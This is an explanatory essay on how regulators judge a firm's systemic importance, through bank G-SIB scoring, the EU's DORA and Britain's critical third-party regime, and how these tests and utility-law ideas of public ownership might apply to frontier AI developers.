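# When a company becomes important enough for public control: consequence of failure, commodification and integration as tests

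## What systemic importance is, and what public control can mean

Most companies are subject only to ordinary law, such as accounting, tax and safety rules, and close when they run out of money. Governments control a minority more closely by sending inspectors into the largest banks, capping what a water company may charge, keeping a veto over the sale of an arms maker, and occasionally buying a firm outright. They have usually done so because of a firm's size or market power. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators worked out a different reason, the harm that a firm's failure would do to everyone else, and people now apply it to AI companies. This potential harm is usually called systemic importance.

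A small company can cause widespread disruption when it stops producing. On 2 May 2018 a fire wrecked the main plant of Meridian Magnesium Products of America, a maker of structural car parts in Eaton Rapids, Michigan. The firm had about 450 employees, according to DustSafetyScience, a website that records industrial dust explosions. Ford had to cut production of its F-Series pickup, the best-selling vehicle in America, and temporarily laid off 7,600 workers. General Motors stopped building full-size vans in Missouri, and Fiat Chrysler and BMW cut output of other models, according to AP's *Parts shortage that hit Ford spreads to more companies*. Few other firms cast magnesium parts. The disruption was brief because Ford salvaged its tooling from the ruined plant and restarted F-150 assembly on 18 May, about a week after halting it, according to Foundry Management & Technology's *Ford Recovers,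 Mag Diecastings Back in Production* (2018).

In the summer of 2018 the retailer Toys "R" Us liquidated its American stores. It had accounted for an estimated 10% to 15% of all US toy sales, and some observers expected the whole market to shrink by a tenth or more. Sales for the year fell 2%, from $22.0 billion to $21.6 billion, as Walmart, Target and others picked up sales, according to Chain Store Age's *With no Toys R Us, toys sales dip*. The annual figure slightly understates the effect of the closure because the chain was still trading for part of the year. But if no other retailer had replaced its sales, losing half a year of that share would have cut the market by 5% or more.

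The closure of Woolworths in Britain followed the same pattern on a larger scale. By Eurofound's count, 807 stores closed and 27,000 people lost their jobs. This was a disaster for those workers, but most shoppers went elsewhere. Retail Week found that the lost sales were spread among supermarkets, Amazon, Marks & Spencer and WHSmith.

Systemic importance is the degree to which a firm's failure would damage people and organisations other than its owners, lenders and staff. Lenders are harder to exclude when the firm is a bank, because banks often borrow from other banks. The lending banks' losses count once those banks can no longer serve their own customers.

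The closest official wording comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments*, which the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates national financial regulators) sent to the G20 governments in October 2009. The three bodies found that in practice G20 members treat an institution as systemic if its "failure or malfunction causes widespread distress", directly or by contagion. They proposed size, substitutability and interconnectedness as criteria. They also warned against a yes-or-no answer, because trouble at a minor lender can start a panic in a slump but not in a good year, and a bank matters less in a country that can quickly transfer a failing bank's business to someone else.

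### Three kinds of failure

The word "failure" covers three events, and a firm can suffer one of them without the others.

An insolvent firm has run out of money, but its work may carry on. UPF-Thompson, a British company with 600 staff, was the only supplier of chassis for the Land Rover Discovery when it went bust in the early 2000s, owing more than £50 million, nearly double its annual sales. The receivers (accountants who run a bankrupt firm for its creditors) demanded about £45 million from Land Rover to secure the supplier's future. Just Auto reported that a stoppage threatened 1,400 production-line workers and possibly 10,000 jobs at other suppliers. Land Rover won two court injunctions that barred the receivers from halting chassis deliveries, then agreed to buy the debt for between £15 million and £20 million, according to a press account relayed by Just Auto.

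Interruption means that the service stops, whatever the state of the firm's finances. In September 2021 the American company CF Industries shut its two British fertiliser plants because of high natural gas prices. The plants also produced carbon dioxide, and CF supplied about 60% of the food-grade carbon dioxide that British food companies used, according to Argus Media's *Metal, fertiliser industries reel from high gas costs*. Five days after the shutdown, ministers agreed to help with the running costs of one plant for three weeks. The UK government's *Government secures agreement to ensure CO2 supplies* (2021) justified the support by the food sector's need for carbon dioxide, not by CF's size.

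Harmful operation means that the firm works more or less as intended and causes damage by doing so. A chemical plant that poisons a river may be profitable and deliver every order on time. Stopping the harm can conflict with the remedy for the other two. An official who halts a dangerous product interrupts the service for everyone who relied on it, and paying a firm's debts to keep it running also prolongs the danger. People who argue over whether an AI company is "too important to fail" often have different events in mind.

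### Substitutes, commodities and dependence

Substitutability is how quickly and fully customers could replace what a firm supplies. It is high for toy shops and very low for firms that clear and settle financial trades, which make sure that the buyer gets the shares and the seller gets the money. In the 2009 guidance, these firms are the example of institutions that matter because markets rely on their service, even where few others have lent them money. According to the guidance, regulators can measure size fairly easily but substitutability much less easily.

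Commodification is the process by which rival products become so alike that buyers choose mainly on price, as most drivers do with petrol. A supplier of such products can still take months to replace, as the case of Nexperia, a Dutch-based chipmaker under Chinese ownership, shows. Its Hamburg factory makes about 100 billion simple components a year, nearly a tenth of the world's standard chips, at one or two cents each, according to *Nexperia-Krise*, an article in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin. Nexperia sends many of them to China for packaging, where they are fitted into tiny casings. When Beijing stopped the export of the packaged chips in autumn 2025, Honda ended up building 110,000 fewer vehicles. Other companies make equivalent chips, but carmakers could not find enough of them at short notice.

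Integration is how much critical services such as payments, power, health care or defence depend on a firm to keep working. A hospital, for example, depends on both its electricity supplier and the company that owns the cables into the building. It can switch supplier with some paperwork, but it cannot change the cable company. Integration and poor substitutability together make a firm's failure dangerous, and neither is enough alone. Bank regulators use the related term "interconnectedness", mainly to describe how financial distress spreads between institutions through their contracts.

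### Forms of public control

Governments have a range of tools for dealing with firms that worry them. The table lists them in rough order of strength, ending with nationalisation.

| Form | What it lets a government do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Require the firm to report its finances, suppliers, risks or accidents |
| Designation and supervision | Name the firm as systemically important, then inspect it and impose extra safeguards |
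| Price and access rules | Cap charges and oblige the firm to serve all customers on fair terms, as utility law does |
| Golden share | Veto named decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer, through one special share |
| Minority public stake | Collect part of the profits and, if the shares carry votes, press the board |
| Temporary administration | Override or replace the managers for a limited time |
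| Full nationalisation | Own the company, and so decide what it does |

Disclosure, supervision and price rules are forms of oversight, which leaves the company in private hands. Oversight can be as light as a duty to file reports or as strict as resident inspectors and the power to halt a product.

The ranking is loose because the terms of an arrangement matter more than its label. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used an emergency law on Nexperia, citing serious shortcomings in its management, to prevent its chips from becoming unavailable in an emergency, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The state bought no shares and normal production continued, but the order let the state block or reverse company decisions, as Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs issued order against Nexperia over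 governance concerns* describes. The order did not secure the supply. A Dutch court separately suspended the Chinese chief executive, Beijing retaliated with the export stop, and the minister suspended the order on 19 November, after China had taken steps to get chips moving again. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a constructive step in the talks.

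The United States, by contrast, took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. By June 2026 the stake's value had grown from $10 billion to $50 billion, and the Reuters columnist Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, still thought it an open question how a government shareholder would use its influence. The Dutch ministry arguably had more control, though it held no shares.

Proposals for AI companies also differ in whether they give the public control or only a share of the returns. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. The shares would go into a public fund that would have votes and board seats and pay dividends to citizens. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) contrasts this with the 5% to 10% stake that technology investors on the *Moonshots* podcast floated as a condition of doing business in America. S. Yash Kalash,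 in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), proposes that governments hold small stakes without votes, which would give the public a share of the returns and leave control with the companies.

### From "too big to fail" to systemic importance

Ideas about which firms the state cannot abandon come mostly from banking, but the phrase "too big to fail" was used earlier about the aircraft maker Lockheed, in a 1975 *Business Week* headline (Farber 2012). Regulators had already acted on the idea in 1972, when they rescued the Bank of the Commonwealth, which had $1.2 billion in assets. They did so partly because they thought the bank was too big to fail and partly, as the Cleveland Fed's *The 1970s Origins of Too Big to Fail* (2017) argues, because they worried about concentration in banking.

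The phrase stuck in 1984, when the US government rescued Continental Illinois, one of the largest American banks. The bank had bought heavily into bad oil and gas loans and paid for them with short-term borrowing. Insured deposits made up only about 15% of its liabilities, so most of its funders had reason to withdraw their money, and in ten days in May it lost about 30% of its funding. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, guaranteed all the bank's creditors and later took 80% of its holding company. Shareholders lost their money and managers lost their jobs. State ownership was temporary, and Bank of America bought what remained in 1994. The rescue cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* explains that the government intervened as much because of the consequences of failure as because of the bank's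 size, since at least 180 other banks had substantial exposure to Continental and it provided services to hundreds.

The public argument, however, was about size. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, told Congress that he had no way to manage the failure of the very largest banks, and his listeners took him to mean the top eleven. Congressman Stewart McKinney answered, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." It is still unclear why the number was eleven, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington.

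A list like that would have been a poor guide to 2008. The Federal Reserve propped up the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG, while Lehman Brothers went under. Weinberg points out in *Support for Specific Institutions* that several of the firms in trouble were not commercial banks, the kind the Fed normally supports. According to the Federal Reserve's own *Support for specific institutions*, it stepped in to avert disorderly failures that would have done worse damage to the financial system and the economy.

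Official language then shifted towards the consequences of failure. The head of the IMF insisted in November 2009 that the core issue was complexity and systemic importance as well as size (IMF 2009). In 2010 the Financial Stability Board defined systemically important institutions as those whose disorderly failure would significantly disrupt the wider financial system and economic activity. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Identifying Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2014) traces this definition to a request from G20 leaders in 2008. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave the crisis inquiry a similar account (Bernanke 2010). Both the Board and Bernanke listed size first among the causes of such disruption, but as one sign of danger among several, and regulators later built a scoring method for banks on that basis. In the United States the Dodd-Frank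 Act of 2010 subjected systemically important firms to closer supervision and required large banks to write "living wills", plans for their own orderly collapse.

Besides costing money, a rescue can lead lenders to expect the state to cover their losses, and lenders who expect this stop watching how much risk a firm takes. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and the Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or “Too Big to Fail” Financial Institutions* explains it. An official list of firms too important to lose may make the problem worse by showing lenders which firms the state is likely to rescue.

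### Who holds which position

Those who follow the post-2008 regulators want to judge a firm by what its failure would do. Some writers have applied this test to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Zhang, in *Are AI Companies Too Big to Fail?*, judged in late 2025 that AI companies already met the tests of size and interconnectedness but did not yet perform a function that society could not do without. Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath emphasizes integration, arguing in *If the AI bubble does burst* that the more schools, hospitals and household finances run on a company's systems, the more certain it is that taxpayers will have to save it.

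Others start by asking who should own what everyone needs. Sanders does, and so in part do the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who hold that the public deserves a share of the proceeds because it paid for the early research and supplied the data. Baig and Annett also argue from the danger of AI, comparing it with nuclear technology, which states keep under their own control. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* sets out their reasoning and rejects most of it. The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that private owners should not hold.

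Writers such as Adam Thierer oppose all of these positions. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he sees demands for political control as accompanying every major new technology.

They disagree partly about facts. If large firms are nearly always the ones whose collapse hurts others, a separate test of consequences adds little, and a network study of Hungarian firms offers evidence on that question. They also worry about different kinds of failure, since Bhardwaj is thinking of insolvency and Ackerman of harmful operation. Another dispute is over whether the rule should use a fixed or a moving threshold. A fixed threshold is a set number, such as a bank's assets or the computing power used to train a model, above which duties apply. A moving threshold is a test whose result for the same firm changes with its substitutes,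 its integration and the consequences of its failure. Even people who agree on which firms matter disagree about whether a government that owns shares can do anything that a supervisor with strong legal powers cannot, or whether it only makes the next rescue more likely.

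## The case for judging firms by the consequences of their failure

People who want to judge firms this way begin with who bears the losses when one fails. A company's owners decide how much to spend on avoiding failure by weighing that spending against what they could lose themselves, which company law limits to the money they put in. Lenders protect their own money in the same way. If a collapse would also stop other people's wages, payments or deliveries, neither group has a financial reason to prevent that damage, because neither would bear its cost. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

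Suppose a payments company has a 3% chance of failing in any year, and its failure would cost its owners and lenders £1 billion and everyone else £9 billion. A backup system costing £50 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. On average it would save the owners and lenders £20 million a year (2% of £1 billion), so they will not buy it. It would save society as a whole £200 million a year, four times its price. Suppose also that a retailer's failure would cost its owners and lenders £5 billion and outsiders only £200 million. If the same backup cut the retailer's risk by the same amount, it would save the owners and lenders £100 million a year, so they would buy it without being told to. The payments company therefore needs a regulator and the retailer does not, even though the retailer's owners and lenders have five times as much to lose.

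On this argument, oversight of a firm should increase with the losses its failure would impose on people other than its owners and lenders. The firm's size matters only where it increases those losses.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets minimum standards for banks worldwide, bases its rules for the largest banks on the same reasoning. *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of its rulebook, accepts that a bank can act rationally in its own interest and still leave the whole system worse off, and adds that expected rescues make matters worse. In the invented example, suppose lenders put up £800 million of the £1 billion and come to believe that the government would repay them. Only the owners' £200 million is then at risk, so the backup is worth £4 million a year to the people who decide whether to buy it.

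One objection is that customers can protect themselves, and it is a good one where a single well-informed customer depends on a single supplier. Land Rover could have paid for a second chassis maker before UPF-Thompson went bust, and it eventually solved the problem with its own money. The objection is weaker when many firms share a supplier, the situation that worried HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, in its *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). A bank knows its own contracts but not its rivals', so it cannot tell that a supplier's failure would bring down the whole industry. Its backup plan may also rely on a spare supplier that has room for one new customer but not for fifty. Carmakers had a similar problem when they all needed substitutes for Nexperia's chips in the same weeks.

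### How supervisors score banks

The Committee scores large banks every year by the damage their failure would do to the global financial system and the wider economy, deliberately leaving out how likely that failure is. A cautious bank and a reckless one therefore get the same score if their business is the same. Supervisors can override a score in exceptional cases, but they cannot do so on the grounds that a bank is risky.

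That follows from the argument, even though it can look unfair to the cautious bank. The expected damage to outsiders is the probability of failure multiplied by the harm it would cause. The score estimates the harm, and regulators then reduce the probability by making the bank hold more capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before anyone else's. If one bank's failure would do twice as much harm as another's, regulators have to make it half as likely so that outsiders are equally exposed to both.

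Five categories count for 20% each:

- **Size** is the bank's total exposures, roughly everything it has lent, invested or promised.
- **Cross-jurisdictional activity** covers its claims and debts outside its home country.
- **Interconnectedness** covers its lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and the securities it has issued.
- **Substitutability** covers payments, the safekeeping of other people's securities (custody), the underwriting of new shares and bonds, and trading volume.
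- **Complexity** covers privately negotiated derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale.

For each indicator, supervisors calculate the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks and express it in basis points, so a bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. They average the indicators within each category, giving underwriting and trading volume half the weight of payments and custody, and then average the five categories. Size is therefore a fifth of the score. It also largely determines which banks are scored, because the sample consists of the world's 75 largest banks, the banks on the previous year's list and any that national supervisors add.

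A bank that scores 130 or more becomes a global systemically important bank (G-SIB). Each further 100 points moves it up a "bucket" with a higher capital surcharge. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's assets, with safer assets counted at less than their full value. The thresholds below come from the Basel Committee's scoring data page, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. The last column counts the banks on the Financial Stability Board's list of 25 November 2026.

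| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

Regulators try to keep the top bucket of the global systemic bank list empty to deter further growth, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026). The new list has the same 29 banks as a year earlier. Only BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and only the Japanese bank MUFG moved down one, according to Gandel's Reuters report, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026). BNP Paribas has until January 2028 to meet the higher capital requirement. In the United States, the Federal Reserve sets the surcharges itself.

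The substitutability category has a special rule. In 2013 the Committee found that the category was pushing up the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than it had intended, so it capped the category at 500 points. Take a bank that scores 300 for size, 200 for interconnectedness, 1,200 for substitutability, 200 for complexity and 300 for cross-jurisdictional activity:

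- With the cap, the bank scores (300 + 200 + 500 + 200 + 300) ÷ 5 = 300. It lands in bucket 2 and owes 1.5%.
- Without the cap, it scores (300 + 200 + 1,200 + 200 + 300) ÷ 5 = 440. It lands in bucket 4, next to JPMorgan, and owes 2.5%.

If the bank has €1 trillion of risk-adjusted assets, the cap lowers its surcharge from €25 billion to €15 billion. The 2019 version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives a milder example, in which the cap reduces a hypothetical bank's substitutability score from 836.6 points to 500. The bank's final score is 283, which puts its surcharge at 1.5%. Without the cap, it would score 350 and its surcharge would be 2%.

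The cap is hard to reconcile with the argument for judging firms by the consequences of their failure. Substitutability comes closest to measuring whether anyone else could do the bank's work, but it can add at most 100 points to the final score (500 divided by five), 30 short of the cut-off. A bank with 6.5% of the sample's total exposures would make the list on size alone, while a bank that handled a third of the sample's payments and did little else would miss it unless supervisors used their judgment to add it. The Committee has said that it wants a better measure of substitutability so that it can drop the cap, but the cap still applies.

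### Technology suppliers under DORA

European lawmakers have applied the idea to companies that are not banks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the EU's law on technology failures in finance. It lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designate a technology supplier as critical. Article 31 lists four criteria, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out numerical measures for them to use in initial screening.

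| Criterion | What a supplier must meet in the first round |
|---|---|
| Effect of a large failure | It serves at least 10% of the firms in one category, such as banks or insurers, and those clients hold at least 10% of the category's assets |
| Importance of the clients | It serves at least one globally important bank, three nationally important ones or one with a very high national score, and also systemic clients that are not banks |
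| Reliance for critical functions | No separate number, but the client counts include only services that support critical or important functions |
| Substitutability | For at least 10% of the firms in a category, no other supplier has the capacity to take over, or moving would be highly difficult |

Suppliers that pass the first round go to a second, in which supervisors judge how badly an interruption would harm the clients, whether those clients depend on one another, and whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors to serve many of them.

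These tests do not include the supplier's revenue, assets or headcount. DORA also measures substitutability more directly than the Basel method does, because its supervisors count the clients that could not move to another supplier. Bank supervisors using the Basel method infer substitutability from market share, but a bank that handles a fifth of all payments might have several rivals able to take over immediately, or none.

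Fixed thresholds can screen out an important supplier. To pass the first round, a supplier must reach 10% both by number of clients and by their assets, so one that ran the core systems of the five largest banks out of a hundred could fail even if those banks held half of all bank assets. Supervisors would then never get to use their judgment on it, unless it had enough clients in some other category.

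The European Supervisory Authorities collected the data from registers in which financial firms must list their technology contracts, then gave each candidate a chance to object, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), an announcement by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. On 18 November 2025 they named 19 companies as critical providers. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. Others run data centres or make specialist financial software, according to *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* by the law firm TLT.

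Designated suppliers pay an annual fee and must let supervisors examine how they manage risk. Supervisors can recommend changes, and a supplier that refuses must explain why. Supervisors can then publicise the refusal and, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service, according to *DORA* (2025) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. That last power is hard to use against the suppliers that most deserve designation, because if banks cannot quickly replace a cloud provider, ordering them to leave it causes the interruption that the law exists to prevent.

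Morgan Lewis also thinks that some companies missing from the list arguably meet the criteria. Widespread technology outages, one of them on the day of publication, had just shown how much services depend on suppliers further down the chain. Outages have continued since designation. Reuters reported that a Google Cloud failure disrupted several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and that a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours. Both companies had been on the list for about a year. These two incidents are weak evidence for or against designation, because a year is a short time to change systems of that size and nobody can know how many outages closer supervision prevented.

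### Britain's critical third parties

Britain adopted a similar regime slowly. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began watching the risk in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few cloud providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. Parliament passed the law in 2023. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no firm until the Treasury named it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

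In July 2026 the Treasury named four cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) as its first critical third parties. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

In Britain, the Treasury may designate a supplier if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. It must consider how much essential activities depend on the services, and how many and what kinds of financial firms use them. It generally acts on the regulators' recommendation and expects each case to take about six months, half of which gives the company time to make its case. Regulators can also recommend taking a firm off the list.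 The test has no 10% thresholds, so a supplier with five giant clients could not avoid designation by falling below one, but a company would find it easier to know in advance whether it qualified under the EU's rules.

British regulators can also make and enforce rules for a designated supplier, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, whereas EU regulators mostly issue recommendations. The British powers are also limited to services that matter to the financial system. BlackRock is the world's largest asset manager, but its statement on the designation was about Aladdin, the investment software it supplies to other financial institutions. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* notes that the second group of designated suppliers extends the regime beyond cloud computing to payments and investment technology.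 Form3, for instance, runs payment systems for banks. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers, so the argument that customers should protect themselves still has some force.

### Carrying the method over to AI

American regulators once extended bank-style designation to a few non-bank companies, and some officials now want to treat AI companies similarly. The Treasury Committee, the British MPs who scrutinise the finance ministry, recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury use the critical third parties regime for AI and cloud providers that the financial sector cannot do without. After the July designations, the committee added that the government might have to name specific AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. Reuters reported in December that several European regulators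 also expect an AI company to join the DORA list.

These plans would cover AI companies only as suppliers to finance. A broader version would cover every sector and raise a developer's duties in steps as its systemic importance grew, much as bank surcharges rise. If customers could switch to a rival's model within days, ordinary law would be enough. If hospitals or grid operators could not replace the model quickly, the developer would have to report incidents and rehearse handing its customers to a competitor. The most systemically important developers might also have to accept resident inspectors. The duties would ease as rivals caught up.

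The Basel formula would not transfer well to AI developers. It measures a bank against other banks, which works because the sample is large and nobody doubts that banking as a whole matters. If there were five equally large AI developers, each would hold 20% of every total and score 2,000 points in each category, or 1,700 overall after the substitutability cap. That is far above the top bucket, and the score would be the same whether the whole economy depended on them or hardly anyone did. DORA's arithmetic is a better model because it measures a supplier against the organisations that depend on it. Supervisors could work out what share of hospitals use a developer's models for critical work, and what share could not switch to another supplier. Hospitals would need to keep the kind of supplier registers that DORA requires of financial firms.

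These regimes deal with insolvency and interruption but not with the third kind of failure, harmful operation. Extra capital makes insolvency less likely, and DORA and the British rules try to prevent interruption. But an AI developer could have plenty of capital, never suffer an outage and still release a model that helps criminals attack a power grid. The externality argument covers that case, since the developer's owners would bear only a small part of the damage. A score that counts dependent customers would miss it, because a model with few users can be as dangerous as a popular one. Compulsory insurance or a capital buffer would help a little by leaving money for victims to claim.

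Dependence has some bearing on AI safety in its own right. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose it through AI disruption alone, without any AI system taking control. By that definition, a country that could no longer distribute food because its logistics ran on a failed AI service would have lost some control, even if the model itself was harmless.

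### Oversight without ownership

The regimes built on this test never lead to ownership, which is an objection to using it as a trigger for nationalisation. The Basel rules require larger capital buffers, and DORA and the British law provide for rules, inspections and publicity. None of them entitles a government to take shares in a firm. The British government needed a separate law to keep a steelworks running in 2025.

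The complaint is that outsiders bear a loss they did not choose. A regulator can answer it by shrinking the loss or by moving it back to investors, and bank rules try to do both. Besides the surcharge, the largest banks must issue bonds and other instruments that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares when a bank is close to collapse, so that investors and creditors bear the loss instead of the state, as Portfolio explains. In the payments example, a similar rule would put the lenders' £800 million back at risk and give them a reason to ask about the backup system. A state owner acting for the whole public would have a reason to buy the backup too, since the public would bear the full £10 billion, but it would also have taken on the £1 billion that private investors now risk.

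Public ownership is not a realistic option for many technology suppliers. The largest cloud providers on the EU and British lists belong to American parent companies, and the British or French government could at most take over a local subsidiary that depends on its parent's software. In January 2026, Clancy and Pielichata reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could also be limited, although the EU list includes some EU subsidiaries.

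Oversight does not always prevent state intervention, either. Credit Suisse was on the G-SIB list, held the extra capital and had a plan for its own orderly collapse. When it failed in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged a sale to UBS, backed by public guarantees, instead of carrying out the plan. The sale made UBS a larger bank.

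## The case for public ownership of essential and commodity services

A water company that never goes bankrupt can still raise its charges, neglect its pipes or refuse to connect a new street, because its customers have nowhere else to go. Bank-style supervision aims to prevent collapse, but utility law grew out of an older worry that a healthy company could mistreat the people who depend on it. Supporters of utility law argue that where customers have no real choice, the public should set the terms of service or own the company.

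### Natural monopoly

Economists call a business a natural monopoly when one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could. This usually happens when the firm has a large cost that stays the same however many customers it has.

Suppose a water network for a town of 10,000 homes costs £4 million a year, and treating and pumping the water costs another £50 a home. One company serving the whole town has an average cost of £450 a home (£4 million ÷ 10,000 + £50). If a second company lays its own pipes under every street and wins half the homes, each company's average cost is £850 a home (£4 million ÷ 5,000 + £50), nearly twice as much for the same water.

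The competition would not last either. Once both networks are built, an extra customer costs only £50 to serve, so each company would rather accept £60 than lose that customer to the other. Neither can recover the cost of its pipes at that price. Potential rivals can foresee this and stay away, which leaves the existing company free to charge far more than £450. A regulator cannot set the price at £50 without bankrupting the company, so regulators usually compromise by capping it near the average cost, including a fair return on the money invested.

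This argument depends on the fixed cost being high. If new technology cut the fixed cost of a network to £400,000 a year, one company could serve the town for £90 a home and two companies could serve it for £130. Many towns would happily pay the extra £40 a home to have a choice.

Even a textbook natural monopoly need not be state-owned. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) lists three common arrangements: a state company, a private monopoly whose regulator limits its returns, and a private operator that runs public assets for a fixed term.

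### Businesses "affected with a public interest"

American judges approached essential businesses through property law. In the 1870s the grain of seven or eight western states passed through Chicago on its way east. Elevators, huge mechanised warehouses, lifted it out of railway cars and into ships. In 1874 nine firms controlled the city's 14 elevators, and every January they published the storage rates they had agreed. An Illinois law of 1871 required the elevators to hold a licence and capped their charge at two cents a bushel for the first 30 days. Munn & Scott, which ran one of the elevators, took no licence and charged more, and a court fined it $100.

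The firm argued that the cap deprived it of property without due process of law. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Waite relied on Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that property stops being purely private once it is "affected with a public interest". Waite thought this happened when the owner's use of it was "of public consequence". The elevators stood at the "gateway of commerce", and he saw them as a "virtual" monopoly.

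In Hale's wharf example, the case for control depends on whether customers have alternatives. A man who builds a wharf may charge whatever his customers will pay, but if it is the only wharf in the port, his charges must be reasonable. Hale also held that a public ferryman had to run on time, keep his boat in order and take a reasonable toll. Waite added that an owner could escape control by ending the public use. None of these rules transferred ownership to the state.

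The Illinois attorney general also argued that the elevators had to accept everyone's grain on equal terms, as railways and other public carriers did. A price cap does little without this duty to serve all comers. An owner who can charge at most two cents could turn away anyone who costs three cents to serve. An owner with a second business could turn away that business's competitors, as a railway that owned a coal mine might refuse to carry other mines' coal.

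In 1923, in a case about a Kansas meat packer, the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the public had become "peculiarly dependent" on a business, which is close to asking about integration. Eleven years later, in the case of a Rochester grocer named Nebbia, the Court gave up trying to limit price control to special businesses. New York had set a minimum shop price for milk of nine cents a quart because its dairy farmers were selling milk for less than it cost to produce. A court convicted Nebbia of selling two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, in effect giving away the bread.

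In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction for breaking the state's milk price controls by five votes to four. It accepted that the milk trade was neither a utility nor a monopoly, but found "no closed class or category" of businesses affected with a public interest. It cited an earlier case in which it had allowed price controls on grain elevators even though about 600 of them stood along one railway in North Dakota. It held that a state could control prices in any industry if it had a good reason and did not act arbitrarily.

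New York regulated milk prices for a reason close to systemic importance. Its legislators feared that farmers who lost money for long enough would become careless about contamination, and that the supply itself might fail. The threat came from too much competition in a commodity. The Court also noted that a state may hold down private firms' prices by going into business itself. After *Nebbia*, American lawmakers could regulate prices in almost any industry, but the doctrine no longer helped them decide which industries to regulate.

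### A rule for choosing the owner

The British law professor McGaughey (2025), in *Is Public Ownership or Privatisation Better?*, a Cambridge working paper, proposes a rule for making that decision. Private ownership gives better results at lower cost, he argues, when other people can get the land, money, materials and skills to start a rival business. He calls such property "accessible". Where it is not, the enterprise does better in public hands. Natural monopoly can make property non-accessible, and so can a network that becomes more valuable as more people join it, or a skill so rare that those who have it can charge what they like. The rule comes down to three questions:

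1. Is the property for personal use or savings? If so, it should be private.
2. If it is for production, is it non-accessible? If so, it should be public.
3. If it is accessible, is there a non-economic reason for public ownership, such as protecting democracy or the environment? If there is none, it should be private.

The third question makes the rule much looser. McGaughey uses the protection of democracy to justify public control of key parts of big technology companies, and anyone who believes a company threatens democracy can reach the same answer regardless of the economics.

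McGaughey compares prices and quality across countries in water, rail, electricity and internet service. About 90% of water in wealthy countries is publicly owned. In Britain, where water is private outside Scotland and Northern Ireland, it costs more than in nearly all the others, and bathing water is worse than in most. Much of the data covers only a single point in time, and he has to explain several exceptions separately, such as high rail fares in thinly populated Norway. His table of 55 economies shows that public ownership is common, but not that it causes prosperity, since by his own scoring India, Indonesia and Turkey have more of it than Denmark. He wants data that track ownership over time, which would be a much better test.

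McGaughey disagrees with the economists Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, who argued in 1997 that private contractors have stronger incentives than public employees to cut costs and innovate. He answers that contractors have employees too, that a government can give its own staff similar incentives, and that voters put more pressure on a government than the market puts on a private monopoly, which has no competitors. He also counts a regulated monopoly's profit as a pure loss to the public.

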